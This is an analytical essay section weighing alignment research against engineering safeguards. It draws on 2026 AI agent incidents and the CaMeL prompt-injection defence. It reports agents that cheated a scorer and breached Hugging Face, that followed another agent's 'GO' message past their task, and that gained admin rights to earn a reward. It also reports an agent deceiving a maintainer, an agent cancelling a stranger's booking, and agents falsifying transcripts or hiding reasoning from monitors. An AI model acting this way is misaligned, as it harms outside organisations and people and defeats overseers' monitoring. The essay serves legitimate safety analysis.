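Long queues and thin profits mean that companies gain less from AI than they could, but agents have also done damage. In 2026, some of the worst cases happened at companies that build models, which fund both alignment research and the software around their models. If alignment had drained money from engineering, the effect should be visible at these companies. Their incidents had many causes, so this section starts with prompt injection, a narrower problem that developers have tackled through both alignment research and the surrounding software.

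### Prompt injection

The airline's agent has to read a passenger's receipt to handle a refund request, even if the receipt contains a planted line saying that a supervisor has approved the refund. Database engineers solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so that nothing a customer types into a form can run as a command. But a language model receives the airline's policy, the passenger's request and the receipt as one sequence of tokens, and the same network interprets all of them. The harness can label the receipt as untrusted, but the model has only learned to give such labels some weight, and a cleverly worded passage may outweigh them.

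What counts as an instruction also depends on the request. If a passenger writes "please do what the attached letter asks", the agent should follow the letter. Großmann cites work by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, who found that classifiers built to detect injections did little better than chance against attacks that manipulate the context. They argue that any fixed policy will either let such attacks through or block legitimate requests.

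Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions by showing it examples and rewarding it for carrying on with the user's task. This helps, but determined attackers have repeatedly got past trained defences. An attacker can try many times and needs only one success. If 1 percent of attempts work and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

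*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) changes the system instead. In its design, CaMeL, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps. A second model reads the untrusted text, but it has no tools and can only supply values that the program asks for, such as a booking number. Ordinary software then runs the program. It tracks where each value came from, and before each action it checks a written policy on how the agent may use values from that source. For a refund, the program might extract the amount from the receipt, compare it with the booking and pay the card on file. The line about the supervisor can't add a step, because the program was complete before any model read the receipt.

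On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks with provable security, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. If each completed request saves the airline $5, losing seven requests in every hundred costs it an average of 35 cents per request. If a successful injection costs $500, CaMeL pays for itself once more than about one request in 1,400 contains an injection that would otherwise have worked.

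CaMeL controls which actions the agent takes, but it can't verify what the agent reads, so a forged receipt could still give the wrong amount. It also works better for refunds, which follow known steps, than for a request such as "deal with everything in this inbox", where the agent can't plan until it has read the messages.

The critics of alignment have a good case on this problem. An airline that wants to stop planted text from triggering refunds would probably gain more from this kind of separation than from another round of training. Training is still needed for tasks that can't be planned in advance, and the first model has to be able to write a correct program.

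### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret code. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline, but agents began leaving one another messages on a shared service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They had already worked out how to calculate the secret codes, but they believed an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them, a check OpenAI had never implemented. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

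OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns of bad behaviour by the models. They cheated, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Großmann quotes one that reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Another paused because it thought the next step was unauthorised, but went ahead when a fellow agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. This closely resembles prompt injection, since the agent treated a message from an unverified source as permission. Other agents saw the same message board and refused to take part.

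Faulty training tasks seem to have encouraged some of this behaviour. In one task from OpenAI's technical report, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent obtained administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and received its reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the breach.

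ExploitGym also had faulty tasks. It included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The misbehaviour came from the model, but better engineering of the training tasks and the test might have prevented much of it.

OpenAI's account of what training did to the model is plausible, but outsiders have not confirmed it. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, delegated much of its analysis to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable", and did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff, search the training data and, ideally, remove parts of that data to see how the behaviour changes.

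The system-level failures are easier to establish. OpenAI ran the test without the instructions, classifiers and automatic reviewer that it uses in its products, partly to measure the models' full abilities. It also had software that scans a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which it used on many training runs and most internal coding, but not on these tests.

In later experiments, OpenAI found that using the harness and instructions from its products could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems. This result is preliminary, and a hundredfold reduction from 700 attacking agents would still leave seven. The number could be lower, because agents drew one another into the attack, but a few capable agents might have been enough to cause the breach. OpenAI also says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That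 result may make the monitor look better than it is, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve it.

Part of the problem was also how OpenAI responded to warnings. A security tool detected unusual activity on 27 June, and staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Another team had noticed agents using a message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. Neither a better-trained model nor a stronger sandbox would have fixed the company's response. OpenAI needed clearer rules about when staff should raise the alarm and who could stop a test.

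### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. The company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that in each one, a Claude model reached the internet while working in or with an outside company's test environment, then gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

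The agents' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines online. The instructions also did not limit where the agents could look for the hidden information. An agent told to attack a simulated network, with no reason to doubt that the network is simulated, does what its developers intended when it attacks. To that extent, the incidents resemble Leveson's chemical reactor more than the breach of Hugging Face.

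The model still made a difference. Lu and Bengio (2026) report in *AI Safety* that an older Claude model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped after reaching the same conclusion. This was not a controlled comparison, because the three models had different tasks, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. But the difference suggests that alignment can limit the damage after the surrounding system has failed.

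Monitoring was weak here as well. The earliest incident dated from April, so evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months when it began its review on 23 July. It had identified all three incidents by the next day. The rate of three incidents in 141,000 runs doesn't measure how often Claude would behave like this when it had the chance, because most runs probably gave it no way to reach a real organisation.

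### A gym class and a software project

Lu, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, and Bengio, of the safety organisation LawZero, discuss two further cases. In one test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. One agent tried to reach its simulated target by adding malicious code to a real, unrelated software project. It invented supporters of the change and pressured the project's maintainer to accept it.

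The other case occurred in ordinary use rather than in a security test. An Australian man who was fourth on the waitlist for a gym class asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the waitlist. The man had not asked for this and immediately told the agent to undo it, but the agent could not restore the reservation.

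| Incident | Model behaviour | Configuration and isolation | Monitoring and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Cheating, persistence, unauthorised cooperation | Flaws in a shared service; product safeguards switched off | Monitor did not cover the test; staff did not act on early signs |
| Anthropic's tests | One model continued after recognising a real target | Machines online by mistake; no limits on where to search | No detection for up to three months |
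| UK AI Security Institute | Attack on an unrelated project; deception of real people | Deliberate internet access; cyber classifiers switched off | Detection only after contact with outsiders |
| Gym waitlist | Cancelled a stranger's reservation | No check on who could cancel | No way to restore the reservation |

The gym could fix its booking system with a simple check, which would also stop dishonest people from abusing it, but that would protect only one gym. Training the model not to cancel strangers' reservations would protect every business with the same flaw, though only from that model. There are many badly designed booking systems and few leading model developers, so the training could be worthwhile even though each flaw is easier to fix in software.

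### Assigning the blame

Lu and Bengio sort the failures in these cases into ten kinds. They attribute two mainly to the model (reward hacking and deception), five mainly to the system (including weak authentication and inadequate monitoring) and three to both (including unauthorised coordination and failing to stop when something looks wrong).

The count doesn't show that systems were more to blame. Lu and Bengio don't weight the failures by importance, and they describe each level as the main location of a failure, not its only cause. Someone could also easily change the count by splitting "deception" into several kinds or merging two of the system-level failures.

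The cost of a fix matters more to spending decisions than whether a failure is attributed to the model or to the system around it. The chance of harm is the chance that an agent attempts something harmful multiplied by the chance that the system fails to stop the attempt, so halving either one halves the chance of harm. At OpenAI, improving the system would probably have been cheaper, because the company already had a monitor that it could have extended to the test.

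The formula also shows that the two kinds of work can substitute for each other, since better training prevents fewer harms when the system catches more harmful attempts. Training that prevents 100 attempts prevents 50 harms if the system misses half of all attempts, but only one if it misses 1 percent.

Großmann gives reasons to doubt that either number can be made very small in general. Training relies on imperfect rewards and does not cover every situation that can arise in use. For sufficiently general systems, no program can always decide at runtime whether an action will cause harm. Even a very low failure rate produces many failures when people use a system millions of times.

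These arguments count against relying on either runtime safeguards or alignment, so they don't support simply moving money from one to the other. They also concern general guarantees, and Großmann accepts that developers may succeed in narrower settings. CaMeL, for example, checks where a value came from, which is much easier than predicting whether an action will do harm. Großmann's one claim about resources is that waiting for a complete solution to alignment could delay measures that society already needs. That is a good reason to fund those measures now, but Großmann also says that alignment research has value and doesn't propose cutting it to pay for them.

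### Whether the layers fail independently

Most of these authors recommend several layers of protection, so that one layer can stop what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail at the same time. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers a hypothetical system of ten layers that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but ten layers are no better than one if they always fail in the same cases.

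Reality is probably somewhere in between. Suppose each layer still fails 10 percent of the time, but in 1 percent of cases a single cause defeats every layer at once, and the failures are otherwise independent. Two layers then fail together in about 1.8 percent of cases and ten layers in about 1 percent, so adding eight layers removes less than half of the risk. Once a company has two or three layers, it should spend more on finding shared causes than on adding layers of the same kind.

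In the 2026 incidents, a single decision or error weakened more than one protection at once. OpenAI chose to test its models under reduced safeguards, which removed the product's instructions, classifiers and automatic reviewer. In Anthropic's tests, the configuration error put the machines online and made the instructions false, which weakened both the isolation and the model's judgement about what it was attacking.

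A capable agent can also cause several barriers to fail together by looking for weaknesses. If it can get through one barrier, it is more likely than a weaker agent to get through the next, and in July the agents shared what they had found. Multiplying the failure rates of the separate barriers would therefore have made OpenAI's tests look much safer than they were.

Monitoring is a separate layer only if the agent can't interfere with it. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two reports may describe different records. Lu and Bengio recommend a monitor that receives copies of an agent's actions through a one-way channel, so that the agent can't alter the monitor's input, and that reports separately to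 a person or an outside control.

Training can also make a monitor less independent. Research cited by Großmann suggests that if a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning, the model may learn to hide that reasoning while still misbehaving. The developer would then see fewer alerts and could mistake this for progress.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. Training from human feedback, training from AI feedback and using weaker models to supervise stronger ones shared almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails under different conditions, even if it fails more often. Their analysis is theoretical and exploratory, and it leaves out monitoring and evaluation. But the same reasoning supports spending on software controls, since an access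 check doesn't depend on whether the model's training worked.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of layers with different weaknesses. A physical safety filter can stop a robot from hitting someone but can't infer when handing over a knife is dangerous, while a model that understands the situation may react too slowly to prevent a collision. Similarly, an airline's gate and a well-trained refund agent can each catch mistakes the other misses.

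### What the developers changed

OpenAI's response addressed both the model and the system around it. The company paused reinforcement learning on models that it planned to release, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It is adding two separate layers of network isolation for risky work. It also now requires its reasoning monitor for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff receive one of the most serious alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

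It also changed how it trains models. Its graders now assess how an agent completed a task, and reward agents for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. New training tasks teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents. This training addresses the "GO" message by changing the model, whereas closing unofficial channels between agents changes the system around it.

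Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests on the day it began its review. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), in a summary marked as AI-generated, also lists a temporary halt in training, stronger security and organisational changes. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. They may well have been doing deployment engineering already, in which case the move was partly from one kind of engineering to another.

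The second training pause in September and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra show that, despite the August measures, OpenAI was still finding problems in both its models and the systems around them more than two months after the breach.

OpenAI has also proposed safety cases that cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan object that safety cases for advanced AI have mostly relied on tests run when a model is ready for release. Engineers in other industries build the argument throughout a system's life. An aircraft is safe because of its designers' decisions, and test flights provide only part of the evidence.

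This criticism applies well to the July breach. OpenAI did not intend to release the main model involved, so a safety case limited to release would not have covered it. If the case had begun with training and covered internal tests, OpenAI would have had to explain what models learn from impossible tasks and why the monitor was missing. Even a broader safety case could become a bureaucratic exercise, which Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", if nobody had the authority to stop a project when the argument failed.

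### Too little of both

These incidents are poor evidence that the companies had done too much alignment work. If they had, the failures would probably have involved well-behaved models in badly built systems. Anthropic's configuration error partly fits, but the breach of Hugging Face does not, because hundreds of agents knowingly went beyond their task. OpenAI's training had rewarded some of the habits involved, and its alignment work had not corrected them.

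The recent failures are much better evidence of too little engineering than of too much alignment research, because the companies had left cheap precautions unused. OpenAI could have extended an existing monitor to its riskiest tests, and Anthropic could have searched its records sooner. An accident alone doesn't prove that a company spent too little on prevention, since preventing every accident would cost more than it was worth.

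The companies also had a financial reason to spend too little on both alignment and containment, because much of the harm fell on other people. Hugging Face had to deal with a breach caused by OpenAI's tests, and Claude entered the systems of three organisations that had not agreed to any test.

OpenAI's trade-off was mostly between safety and speed. It says its response took substantial engineering effort and delayed its most advanced research. During that delay, it expanded both alignment training and containment.
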